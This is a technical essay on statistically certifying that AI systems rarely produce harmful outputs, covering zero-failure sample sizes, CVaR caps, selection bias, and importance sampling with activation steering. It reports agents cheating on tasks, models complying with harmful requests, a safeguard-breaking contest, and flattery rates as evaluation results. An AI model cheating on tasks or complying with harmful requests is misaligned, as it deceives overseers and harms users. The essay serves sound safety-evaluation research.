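Many failure rates that evaluators publish today are much higher than one in 10,000, which makes them much easier to measure. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One of its benchmarks gives, for each of 20 models, the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that 0.8% was the lowest rate among the models tested and that the highest was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

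Estimating a rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 60 independent runs if the rate is 62.8%, 12,400 if it is 0.8%, and a million if it is one in 10,000.

If every instance of cheating counts as a loss of 1, even the best agent has 80 times the harm rate that the running example allows. At α = 0.999, cheating fills the whole tail for every model, so all 20 have a CVaR of 1. The plug-in check is enough to reject them. If each attempt uses 1,000 independent runs, an agent that cheats 0.8% of the time would pass about once in 3,000 attempts. Sample size becomes a problem only when a system is close to the cap.

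The uncertainty is large even at these rates. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which cheated in 4.1% of runs. About 140 independent runs would give an interval this wide. If an agent completed 140 such runs without cheating, the tester could rule out only rates above about 2%, more than 200 times the cap.

The true rates are higher still if the grader misses harmful outputs. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, uses an automated monitor to find cheating in its own evaluations, and treats the results as lower-bound estimates because the monitor may miss some instances. A tester who knows the grader's detection rate can adjust the zero-failure test for missed cases. If the grader catches 80% of harmful outputs, the required sample rises from about 30,000 outputs to about 37,500.

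### The argument that testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Engineers of life-critical software faced the same problem decades ago. The usual target in civil aviation is at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take about 340 years. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot establish such rates. They also rejected the popular workaround of running several independently written programs and multiplying their failure probabilities. Multiplying assumes that the programs fail independently, and confirming that would take as much testing as measuring the combined system directly.

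Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), with an argument about what a clean record is worth. Suppose the tester begins with no idea of the failure rate, and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After N clean outputs, the probability that the next N will also be clean is

$$\frac{N+1}{2N+1}\approx\frac12.$$

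A model that has produced 30,000 harmless outputs has only about an even chance of producing 30,000 more without harm. A clean record justifies confidence only about a much shorter run of future outputs, but a widely used model may produce more outputs in its first minutes of service than in its entire evaluation.

The argument is weaker for a cap of one in 10,000. Each aircraft accumulates flight hours one at a time, but a developer can generate 30,000 outputs in parallel in an afternoon. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, people made 5.7 million attempts to break the safeguards of 26 models, or about 220,000 per model. The contest shows that evaluators can collect test conversations on the scale that the exact test requires, although the attempts were not independent draws from ordinary use, because attackers learn from what works.

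Another reply is that testers rarely start from complete ignorance. Suppose other evidence makes a tester 90% sure that a system is essentially harmless, and the only alternative is a system at twice the cap. A harmful system of that kind gets through 10,000 outputs cleanly 13.5% of the time, so after a clean test the probability that the system is harmful falls from 10% to

$$\frac{0.1\times0.135}{0.9+0.1\times0.135}\approx1.5\%,$$

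with a third of the outputs that the zero-failure test needs. Littlewood and Strigini accepted this kind of reasoning, but pointed out that the prior confidence then has to be strong and has to come from somewhere. If the tester had started at 50%, the same clean test would have left a 12% chance that the system was harmful. An engineer can point to a proof or an inspection of the code to justify a high starting figure. An AI developer would need comparable evidence about the model, obtained by some means other than sampling its outputs.

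The old argument applies fully to harms that society would tolerate only once in a billion outputs. A company that already produces three billion outputs in a few days of service could generate the three billion needed for the test, but someone would have to grade them. At a minute each, human graders would need 50 million hours, or about 25,000 working years.

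## Choosing a system on the same sample that tests it

A system whose tail risk is twice the cap passes the plug-in check on 10,000 outputs 41% of the time, provided the developer chose the system before seeing any results. In practice, developers compare many candidates, such as checkpoints from one training run or different system prompts, and release the best one that passes. Each extra candidate is another chance for a system over the cap to pass by luck.

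Suppose ten candidates all have twice the permitted harm rate, and the developer tests each on its own 10,000 outputs. Each candidate has a 41% chance of passing. The chance that all ten fail is 0.594¹⁰, or about 0.5%, so at least one passes 99.5% of the time. Testing all ten on the same prompts makes their results positively correlated, which lowers the chance that at least one passes, but never below 41%.

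If the developer releases the candidate with the fewest harmful outputs in testing, that candidate will have produced none in 77% of such comparisons. Its sample CVaR averages 0.024, while its true CVaR is 0.2.

Adding a safe candidate may not help. Suppose nine useful candidates have a true tail risk of twice the cap, and a tenth, less useful one has half the cap. A developer who releases the most useful candidate that passes will, 99% of the time, release one that breaks the cap. The insurer's sampled allocation rises to the sample cap for the same reason.

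### The winner's curse in AI evaluations

Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. The highest of several noisy scores is usually high partly by luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the bias on public AI leaderboards. They repeatedly drew smaller samples of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models again on each, and recorded how far each new winner's score exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then rescaled the result for the smaller samples to estimate how much of the leader's score was luck. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two of 173 models shared the lead with 79.2%, and correcting for luck lowers this to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the correction.

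Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the winner's score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. Xu and colleagues also chose winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. In this test, the correction cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

Searching for a better prompt has the same effect. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tuned prompts for eleven models on mathematics and law questions. On the items used to pick it, the winning prompt scored on average 1 to 3 points above the paper's reference value. Part of that gap isn't luck, because the reference is a weighted average over a shortlist of prompts, while the winner is a single prompt. *TAME* (2026), which studies when a self-improving system should accept a change, cites a larger gap for the prompt optimiser OPRO, whose training accuracy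 was 5 to 20 points above its test accuracy.

A one-point error hardly matters when the score is 79%, but for rare harm the error can be nearly as large as the quantity being estimated, as it was for the best of the ten candidates.

Requiring the winner to pass a threshold makes the bias worse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a single change that makes a model worse by an amount e, measured with normal noise of standard deviation e. The measurement is unbiased, but the self-improvement loop accepts the change only if it looks like an improvement. When the change is accepted, the measurement is too favourable by 1.53e on average, so a harmful change appears to help by about half of e. The plug-in check has a similar bias. When a system whose true CVaR is twice the cap passes the check, its sample CVaR averages 0.067, a third of the true value.

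### A bound that covers every candidate

Wang and Ahmed deal with selection by bounding the error for all candidates at once. Let g(x) be the true value of the capped quantity for candidate x, and g_N(x) its average over N outputs. Write S(c) for the set of candidates with g(x) ≤ c, and S_N(c) for those with g_N(x) ≤ c. They bound the probability that

$$S(K-\varepsilon)\subseteq S_N(K)\subseteq S(K+\varepsilon).$$

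The left inclusion means that every candidate at least ε below the cap passes. The right one means that no candidate that passes exceeds the cap by more than ε. If there are |X| candidates, the bound is

$$P\bigl(S(K-\varepsilon)\subseteq S_N(K)\subseteq S(K+\varepsilon)\bigr)\ge 1-2|X|\,e^{-N\varepsilon^2/2\sigma^2},$$

where σ² is the largest variance, over the candidates, of one output's contribution to the average. The exponential term limits the chance that one candidate's average is wrong by more than ε in one direction. Adding up these chances over two directions and |X| candidates gives the factor 2|X|. The sum is valid even if the candidates' results are correlated, so the developer can test them all on the same prompts. To keep the total chance of error at or below β, the sample must satisfy

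$$N\ge\frac{2\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2|X|}{\beta}.$$

In the running example, harm is rarer than the tail fraction, so the best threshold is t = 0 for every candidate and there is no need to search over t. Each output then contributes 1,000 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not. For a system at the cap, the variance of this contribution is about 100. With ten candidates, ε = 0.05 and β = 0.05, the formula gives

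$$N\ge\frac{2\times100}{0.05^2}\,\ln\frac{20}{0.05}=80{,}000\times5.99\approx479{,}000$$

outputs from each candidate. A thousand candidates would need about 848,000 each, less than twice as many, because the number of candidates enters only through a logarithm. The riskiest candidate has a larger effect. If one of the ten is at twice the cap, σ² is 200 and the required sample doubles.

Even 479,000 outputs guarantee only that a passing system has a CVaR of at most 0.15. To guarantee 0.1, the developer has to apply a stricter cap to the sample. With ε = 0.025 and a sample cap of 0.075, every passing system complies and every system with a CVaR of 0.05 passes, but the sample grows to 1.9 million outputs. An exact binomial test can do nearly as well with about 530,000 outputs per candidate. It keeps the chance of passing any non-compliant system among the ten below 5%, and it passes each system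 with a CVaR of 0.05 about 95% of the time.

### Continuous choices and the factor 1/(1−α)

An insurer's allocation can vary continuously, so there is no finite list of candidates to add up. Wang and Ahmed therefore cover the possible choices with a grid, bound the error at each grid point, and assume that the loss changes gradually between points. For a CVaR cap, the threshold t adds one dimension to the k quantities being chosen, and the bound becomes

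$$1-2\left[1+\left(\frac{D_x}{\nu}\right)^{k}\frac{D_t}{\nu}\right]e^{-N\varepsilon^2/8\sigma^2}.$$

D_x and D_t are the widths of the ranges for x and t, and ν is the grid spacing, which is proportional to 1−α. A smaller tail fraction requires a larger sample because it makes the grid finer, which adds a term proportional to (k+1) ln(1/(1−α)) to the logarithm, and because it raises σ². Like the variance of the sample CVaR, σ² grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1−α) when t is near the VaR. Going from α = 0.99 to α = 0.999 takes roughly ten times as many draws, plus a little more for the finer grid.

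The number of adjustable quantities, k, matters more for AI. With σ² = 100 and ε = 0.05, each one adds 320,000 × ln(D_x/ν) to the required sample size, so the bound is useless when those quantities are the weights of a neural network.

In *Combating Conservativeness in Data-Driven Optimization under Uncertainty*, Lam and Qian (2019) attribute the excess margin to covering every possible choice, even though the optimiser returns only one. A margin wide enough for all of them can exclude good solutions that were never at risk of violating the constraint.

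Wang and Ahmed also assume light tails. Oliveira and Thompson (2017), in *Sample average approximation with heavier tails I*, consider this assumption too optimistic for problems with CVaR, which people use because they fear extreme losses. Their later bounds require little more than finite variance. If the constraints are convex and some choice satisfies them with room to spare, solving the sample problem with tightened constraints gives a feasible, nearly optimal solution with high probability. The margin of tightening depends partly on how sensitive the sampled losses are to the choice, so the developer cannot fully calculate it in advance.

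### A step that fails for rare harm

The exponent ε²/2σ² in Wang and Ahmed's bound comes from large deviations theory, which gives the probability that an average of N independent terms is too high or too low by ε as at most e^(−NI). The rate I depends on the distribution, and a Taylor expansion gives

$$I=\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\sigma^2}+o(\varepsilon^2).$$

The proof then assumes that I is at least ε²/2σ², which does not follow from the expansion because the remainder can be negative. For rare harm, it is negative in one direction.

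For harmful outputs at a rate p, the exact rate of decay for an observed rate a is

$$I=a\ln\frac{a}{p}+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-p}.$$

If the harm rate p is 1 in 10,000, an error of 0.05 in CVaR corresponds to an error of half that rate, so a is either 1.5 or 0.5 in 10,000.

| Direction of error | Exact rate I | ε²/2σ² | Step holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample overstates the risk | 1.08 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | No |
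| Sample understates the risk | 1.53 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | Yes |

For any harm rate up to one half, the step holds when the sample makes a harmful system look better than it is, which is the error that matters for safety. This is because a sample can easily contain a few more harmful outputs than expected but cannot contain fewer than zero. The step fails when the sample makes a system look worse than it is, so the bound can understate how often a good system fails.

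The bound can also fail. For a single candidate at half the cap, tested on a million outputs with ε = 0.05, it gives a maximum chance of wrong rejection of about 3 in 100 billion, but the true chance is about 16 in 100 billion. The difference is negligible in practice and there is a simple fix. Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound that accounts for the largest possible contribution of one output, replaces 2σ² with 2σ² + 2ε/(3(1−α)). This raises the number of outputs required for ten candidates from 479,000 to about 559,000.

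### Tighten, solve, validate

Wang and Ahmed call their own sample sizes "overly conservative in practice", and propose a procedure that checks only the solution the optimiser returns:

1. Set a working cap equal to K.
2. Draw a sample of N cases and find the best solution that meets the working cap on it.
3. Draw a fresh and much larger sample, and compute the average û of the capped quantity for that solution, with its standard error s.
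4. Compute z = (K − û)/s. If z is at least 2, accept the solution. Otherwise lower the working cap by a small step and return to step 2.

The fresh sample removes the winner's curse because its cases were not used to choose the solution. For CVaR, step 3 can keep the threshold t that the optimiser found. Any t gives a value at or above the true CVaR, so a poor threshold makes the check stricter.

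The procedure was tested on portfolios of 10 to 20 stocks, chosen from 95 in the S&P 100, with between 5% and 25% of the money in each stock. Modelling monthly returns as jointly normal made it possible to compute the exact optimum for comparison. Each optimisation used N = 2,000 draws and each validation used 50,000. The caps to be met were between 5 and 14, and the working cap fell in steps of 0.2.

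With the cap at 10, the accepted portfolios' expected returns were 1.1% below the true optimum at α = 0.90 and 2.6% below it at α = 0.99. With α fixed at 0.95 and the cap varied, the shortfall was between 0.5% and 4%. No accepted portfolio had a higher expected return than the true optimum, which would have proved that it exceeded the CVaR cap. Wang and Ahmed did not report the portfolios' exact CVaRs, although they could have calculated them from the normal model. Their evidence that the portfolios meet the cap comes from the validation sample, where z ≥ 2 corresponds to 97.7% confidence under a normal approximation.

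That approximation is reasonable for their portfolios, since 50,000 draws put 500 cases in the worst 1%. It is poor for rare harmful outputs. In the running example, 50,000 outputs with k harmful ones give û = 0.02k and s ≈ 0.02√k, so z is (5−k)/√k. The rule accepts a system with one or two harmful outputs. With none, the standard error is zero and z is infinite, so the rule accepts a clean sample of any size. A system exactly at the cap produces five harmful outputs on average, and passes with probability

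$$e^{-5}\left(1+5+\frac{5^2}{2}\right)\approx12.5\%,$$

over five times the 2.3% that z ≥ 2 is supposed to allow. An exact binomial test at the 2.3% level would accept only a sample with no harmful outputs.

The loop adds another error because it continues until a solution passes. If five successive solutions were all exactly at the cap, the chance that at least one passed would be 49%. Lowering the working cap should make later solutions safer, so the real chance is probably smaller, but the procedure doesn't bound it.

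The developer can fix both problems by using exact tests and dividing the permitted error among the rounds, for example 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous round's share for each round after that. The total then stays below 5% however many rounds there are. For a test that allows no harmful outputs, the first round needs about 36,900 fresh outputs, and each later round needs about 6,900 more than the one before.

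### Testing all the candidates at once

A developer can test a fixed list of candidates at once and release the most useful one that passes. The simplest correction for this, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of candidates. For the test that allows no harmful outputs, this requires a modest increase in sample size. The middle column below assumes that every candidate is exactly at the cap and that their results are independent.

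| Candidates | Chance that at least one passes without correction | Outputs per candidate with correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30,000 |
| 10 | 40% | 53,000 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 76,000 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 99,000 |

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) uses this correction to choose the instructions for an AI filter that blocks malicious requests. The method caps the share of attacks that the filter misses. A prompt optimiser writes the candidate instructions using only training data. The method then uses separate data to compute an exact binomial upper limit on each candidate's miss rate, dividing the allowed error probability among the candidates. Of the candidates whose limit is within the cap, it chooses the one that lets through the most harmless requests. If none qualifies, it releases nothing. On four datasets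 covering several types of attack, the selected filters consistently stayed within the cap on further held-out data.

For graded harm, *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) computes an upper bound on the CVaR of each candidate prompt. Like Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound for a single system, this bound is the CVaR of a deliberately pessimistic loss distribution. With a stated probability, every prompt the method returns meets the cap, so the developer can choose any of them, even using the same data. The guarantee requires test cases drawn independently from the distribution the model will face in use.

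Lam and Qian combine the two approaches by using half the data to solve the problem with several safety margins and the other half to validate all the solutions together. Their correction accounts for the correlation between solutions, so it can be less conservative than Bonferroni's when the solutions are similar. But it too relies on a normal approximation, and the error term in their theorem grows as the permitted failure rate falls. With ten candidates, 50,000 outputs and a limit of one failure in 10,000, that term is about 15 before multiplying by an unspecified constant. The theorem subtracts this term from a probability, so it guarantees nothing here. Even a million outputs would only reduce the term to about 12. The method may still work better than the bound suggests, but an exact test is safer for failures this rare.

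### Using the same test set again

Fresh test prompts are expensive if people have to write or label them, so developers reuse old ones. How much this weakens the test depends on what information from each test the developer uses to find new candidates. If the developer sees which prompts led to harmful outputs and trains the model to refuse those prompts, the next candidate can pass without being any safer on other prompts.

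*TAME* proves a bound for a search that learns only whether each candidate passed. This restriction works because it limits the number of possible histories, and therefore the number of candidates the search could propose. Suppose the search stops at the first pass and makes at most ten attempts. When it proposes its seventh candidate, it knows only that the first six failed, so the ten candidates might as well have been fixed in advance. The correction for ten candidates applies, and one set of 53,000 prompts is enough. If the search continues after a pass, ten rounds allow up to 1,023 different candidates, depending on the sequence of passes and failures, and correcting for all of them takes about 99,000 prompts. Reusing the set reduces the number of prompts needed, but the developer still has to run each new candidate on the whole set.

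Jawad and colleagues give the search slightly more information. Their adaptive method first uses the training data to compute an upper limit on a new prompt's miss rate, and rejects the prompt if that limit exceeds the cap. Otherwise it consults the protected data. If the upper limit from those data is lower than the training limit, the search receives only the training limit. If it isn't, the search receives a rounded estimate and the method deducts the failure from a fixed budget. The search has to stop when the budget runs out.

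Selection bias can make it safer to reuse a sample. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, study the decision to replace a selected model with an updated version. Luck inflates the old model's score on the selection sample, so the update has to beat an unfairly high score. They prove that an exact paired test on the same sample keeps the chance of accepting a useless update at or below 5%, even if the candidates' results are correlated. This requires that the developer chose the old model because it had the best score, and fixed the recipe for the update before seeing the sample. They also find that tests based on a normal approximation exceed their stated error rate.

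The protection applies only to comparisons. If the score is the number of harmless outputs, the reused sample can support a claim that the update causes less harm than the old model, but not a claim that either model meets the cap. The old model's luck on that sample makes it look safer than it is.

### The tail risk of the whole procedure

A fresh sample gives an estimate of the chosen system's risk that is free of selection bias. A regulator overseeing many developers, or a developer with many releases, also has to consider how often the procedure chooses badly. Average scores already account for this, because the average over all releases is the average of the chosen systems' averages. But the CVaR of losses pooled across releases can exceed the average of the separate CVaRs, as it can for the insurer's repeated allocations, and Besbes and Rieger measure the gap.

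They compare a procedure that learns from data with an ideal decision-maker who knows the true distribution. The procedure's excess tail risk, or regret, has two parts:

$$\underbrace{\text{pooled CVaR}-\text{best CVaR}}_{\text{regret}}=\underbrace{\text{average CVaR}-\text{best CVaR}}_{\text{post-sample regret}}+\underbrace{\text{pooled CVaR}-\text{average CVaR}}_{\text{sample-risk premium}}.$$

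Post-sample regret is the loss from choosing worse actions than the ideal decision-maker would. The sample-risk premium is the extra tail risk from choosing different actions on different samples.

The premium can be positive even when every choice is optimal. In one of the paper's examples, α is 0.5 and there are two actions. The first always loses 1, and the second loses 2 with probability 1/4 and nothing otherwise, so both have a CVaR of 1. Suppose a procedure picks the first action a quarter of the time, depending on its data. It then loses 2 with probability 3/16, 1 with probability 1/4, and nothing otherwise. The worst half of its losses averages 1.25, which is 0.25 more than the CVaR of either action, so the premium is 0.25.

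The premium vanishes only if a single threshold t minimises the CVaR formula for practically all the actions the procedure might choose. In the running example, t = 0 is a minimiser for every system with a harm rate of at most one in 1,000, so choosing among such systems carries no premium. A procedure that rarely makes a serious mistake does carry one. Suppose a procedure releases a harmless system 90% of the time, and one that causes harm in 5 of every 1,000 outputs the other 10%. The separate CVaRs are 0 and 1, and their weighted average is 0.1, which just meets the cap. The pooled harm rate is 5 in 10,000, so the pooled CVaR is 0.5.

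Besbes and Rieger work out how fast each part shrinks under sample average approximation as the sample size n grows. The chosen action approaches the best one at a rate of 1/√n in both cases below.

| Loss distribution at the VaR | Post-sample regret | Sample-risk premium |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth, with a positive density | 1/n | 1/n |
| An atom whose loss value moves with the action | 1/n | 1/√n |

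When the distribution is smooth, a small error in the action has only a second-order effect on both parts. If the distribution has an atom that moves with the action, that lump of probability lands at a slightly different loss for each sample, and no single threshold fits them all, so the premium shrinks only in proportion to the error. The atom at zero harm in the running example does not cause this slower rate, because it stays at zero whichever system the developer chooses.

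In the numerical examples, the premium makes up between 74% and 97% of the regret. For a smooth loss with truncated exponential outcomes, its share rises from 74% with 100 observations to 85% with 1,600. In a newsvendor problem, where a retailer orders stock before knowing the demand, it rises from 76% with 110 observations to 97% with 6,430.

Although the share grows, total regret in the newsvendor problem falls from 0.0098 to 0.0014 over the same range. The best possible order earns an average profit of 0.0125 in the worst tenth of cases, so the procedure gives up about 78% of that profit with the small sample and 11% with the large one.

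Besbes and Rieger study the choice of a single number to minimise CVaR, with no cap. Their rates therefore do not give the size of the premium for a developer who chooses among models or tunes many weights under a cap. The decomposition still holds for any selection procedure.

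## Estimating failures too rare to count

A test with no failures needs about 30,000 outputs to support a limit of one harmful output in 10,000, and a limit ten times stricter needs ten times as many. Two methods aim to estimate lower rates from fewer outputs. Importance sampling draws outputs from an altered model that fails more often, then corrects for the alteration. It assumes that the altered model fails in the same ways as the original. Extreme value extrapolation measures the risk of many prompts and extends the trend among the riskiest ones to untested prompts, assuming that the trend continues.

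Both use prompt-level risk, the probability that a given prompt yields a harmful output. This probability can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 because a language model samples each word partly at random, so it may refuse a request thousands of times before it complies.

Research on such small probabilities in language models is recent. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated how often a particular word is a model's most likely next word when the input is random. In 2026 Jake Dorman and colleagues estimated how often a small story-writing model produces text with extreme readability scores. Neither project measured harm.

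### One answer compared with 10,000

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* shows how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. The experimenters gave five open models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without trying to get around the models' safeguards. For each request, a model first gave one greedy answer, choosing the most likely word at every step, and then 10,000 random answers. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful.

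| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column is sensitive to mistakes by the judge. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never produced one. The low figure for Olmo-3 suggests that the judge makes fewer mistakes than this. If every Olmo-3 answer it flagged were a false alarm, and all requests were equally prone to false alarms, the false-alarm rate would be about 2 in 100,000. The judge may do worse on other models' answers, but the increases are probably mostly real.

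The column also doesn't show rates. A request counts the same whether the model complied once or 5,000 times, but a cap on tail risk depends on how often the model complies.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Let P(x) be the probability that the original model gives output x to a fixed prompt, and let h(x) be 1 if x is harmful and 0 otherwise. Let Q(x) be the probability of x under the altered model, which statisticians call the proposal. Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) gives

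$$p=\sum_x P(x)h(x)=\sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,h(x)=E_Q\bigl[w(X)h(X)\bigr],\qquad w(x)=\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The tester draws N outputs from the proposal, gives each harmful one its weight w, and divides the total weight by N. The expected value of this estimate is exactly p, provided that Q(x) is positive for every harmful output the original model can produce. This is called the support condition. If the proposal can never produce some of those outputs, the total leaves them out and the estimate is too low on average.

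Suppose one in 10,000 of the original model's outputs is harmful, one in five of the proposal's is, and the proposal makes every harmful output 2,000 times as likely. Each harmful output then has a weight of 1/2,000. In 500 outputs from the proposal, the tester expects 100 harmful ones, which gives an estimate of 100/(2,000 × 500), or one in 10,000. The relative error is about 9%. Estimating the rate by counting would take 1.25 million outputs from the original model to reach the same relative error.

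Real proposals do not raise every probability equally. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two things that determine the error:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2}=\frac1N\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{D}{r}\right].$$

Here r is the share of the proposal's outputs that are harmful, and D is the variance of those harmful outputs' weights after each is divided by their mean weight. Ordinary sampling has D = 0, but its error is large because r = p, which is tiny. A failure-prone proposal raises r, which shrinks the first term, but it may also increase D by oversampling some harmful outputs relative to others. In the example, a D of 10 would raise the relative error from 9% to 33%.

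In finance, the gain can be very large. Deo and Murthy show that with a suitable proposal, the number of samples needed to estimate CVaR grows more slowly than any positive power of 1/(1−α), while ordinary sampling needs roughly 1/(1−α). Their proposals rely on a known formula for the loss and known properties of the distribution. An AI developer can compute the probability of any given answer but has no formula for determining which answers are harmful.

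### The steering method and its results

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* builds its proposal by steering, which alters a model's internal activations as it writes. For harmful requests, steering makes the model less likely to refuse. Strong steering produces more harmful answers, but also stranger ones that the original model would hardly ever give. The method therefore blends the steered model's word probabilities with the original's, and can switch back to the original model after the first few words. A search over 10% of the requests chooses the settings, and the method then uses the same proposal for all of them.

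With 500 outputs, the method could estimate risks of around one in 10,000. Across the benchmarks, its estimates matched brute-force ones with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs, a useful reduction but far smaller than the factor of 2,500 in the idealised example. The method was also used to estimate how often two models flattered users or invented facts in reply to innocent but leading questions. It did at least as well as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

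The brute-force estimates used only 10,000 outputs per request, which makes the comparison less reliable for rare failures. Ten harmful outputs in 10,000 give a 95% interval from about 5 to 18 in 10,000. If the true risk is one in 10,000, the sample has a 37% chance of containing no harmful output, and the comparison excluded requests where this happened. The remaining brute-force estimates are therefore too high, at 1.6 in 10,000 on average. If the true risk is one in 100,000, about 90% of requests are excluded, and the estimates for the rest are at least ten times too high.

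The paper nevertheless reports some much smaller estimates, including 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4. Brute-force sampling of 10,000 outputs can't distinguish that rate from 5 in 100,000, because even at the higher rate, all 10,000 outputs would be harmless 61% of the time.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the steering method on Llama-3.1-8B, with less favourable results. The test used 1,024 outputs per estimate and averaged five runs.

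| Kind of request | Risk from 10,000 ordinary outputs | Steering estimate | Harmful share of the steered outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 2.34% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 1.88% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.39% |

The last column suggests that the search was at fault. In two of the three categories, the steered model caused harm less often than the original, so the search had failed to find a failure-prone proposal. Liu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and a better search might have done better. Still, a developer who adopts steering should check that the proposal fails more often than the original model.

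Sampling from a proposal that fails often can still give a noisier estimate than plain counting. In another of their tests, a small model wrote toxic stories about once in 80,000 outputs, while a steered version wrote them 45% of the time. Over 40 runs of 14,336 outputs each, the estimate from the steered model had a standard deviation of 3.7 in 100,000, compared with 2.9 in 100,000 for plain counting. The weights were so uneven that they cancelled the benefit of seeing thousands of toxic stories.

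The rival method, weighted ensemble sampling, generates many answers at once from the original model instead of a proposal, pausing them at intervals. At each pause, it copies the partial answers that look most likely to turn harmful, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights to keep the total probability unchanged. Its estimates for the three categories were 14% too low, 16% too low and 26% too high. On the toxic stories, its best versions needed about half as many outputs as counting.

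### Failures that the proposal misses

Suppose a model has two kinds of failure. Kind A occurs in 5 outputs per 100,000 and kind B in 15, so the total is twice the cap of one in 10,000. A proposal produces A in a fifth of its outputs but B only once in a million. In 500 outputs, the tester will almost certainly see about 100 cases of A and none of B. The estimate is close to 5 in 100,000, half the cap, and its relative error appears to be about 9%.

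The estimate is still correct on average over many tests. An output of kind B turns up in one test out of 2,000, and its weight of 150 pushes the estimated harm rate to 30%. In the other 1,999 tests, the estimate is a quarter of the true risk.

The tester can't detect this from the weights. A common diagnostic is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted outputs that would carry as much information as the weighted ones. Yang and colleagues point out that it can be high even when the proposal misses whole groups of failures, because it depends only on the weights of outputs the tester has seen.

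Liu and colleagues demonstrated the error by widening the definition of a toxic story after sampling. The steering estimate was within about 3% of the reference for the original definition. For three progressively wider definitions, the same outputs gave estimates that were 20%, 36% and 58% too low, because the proposal was not designed to favour the newly included failures. A developer who discovers a new kind of harm after the test would face the same problem with steering, but weighted ensemble samples remain usable.

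The blending in the steering method guarantees the support condition but still allows very large weights. If the original model contributes half of the probability at each word, a 100-word answer can be up to 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely under the proposal than under the original. Drawing half of the complete answers directly from the original model is safer, because no weight can then exceed 2. But any failure that the steered model never produces can then appear only among the answers drawn directly. Ruling out a rate of such failures above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 direct outputs, as many as the zero-failure test. Importance sampling therefore reduces the number of outputs needed to measure known kinds of failure, but not the number needed to rule out unknown ones.

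Better proposals can at least cover more kinds of failure. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) trains a second model to find bad outputs so that the first can learn to avoid them. The training objective penalises the second model for missing any kind of bad output the first might produce.

Yang and colleagues instead retrain the model's weights to make a chosen event more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the original. They tested this method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. Most events were the appearance of a particular word, chosen because the model's next-word probabilities then give an accurate reference. For events rarer than one in 10 million, 128 outputs from the small model GPT-2 gave 95th-percentile errors that averaged 1.2 orders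 of magnitude, a factor of about 16. They report that Dorman's method found no cases of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

So importance sampling can estimate extremely small probabilities to within roughly an order of magnitude. But a particular word is much easier to search for than harm in general, which can take many forms. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, also warn that existing estimators can collapse to zero or become biased in the rarest cases.

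The method is also demanding in practice. Steering needs access to the model's internals, which outside auditors often lack. Long answers make the weights unstable. If the proposal makes each of 200 words 5% less likely than the original does, the answer's weight is about 28,500, and agents that work for hours produce far longer outputs. Grading errors also matter more when harm is this rare, since a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 is 100 times a true harm rate of one in a million.

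### Putting a weighted estimate into the cap

Deo and Murthy give the weighted version of the sample CVaR. With outputs from the proposal, each excess over the threshold gets its weight:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha=\min_{t\ge0}\left\{t+\frac{1}{N(1-\alpha)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,(L_i-t)_+\right\}.$$

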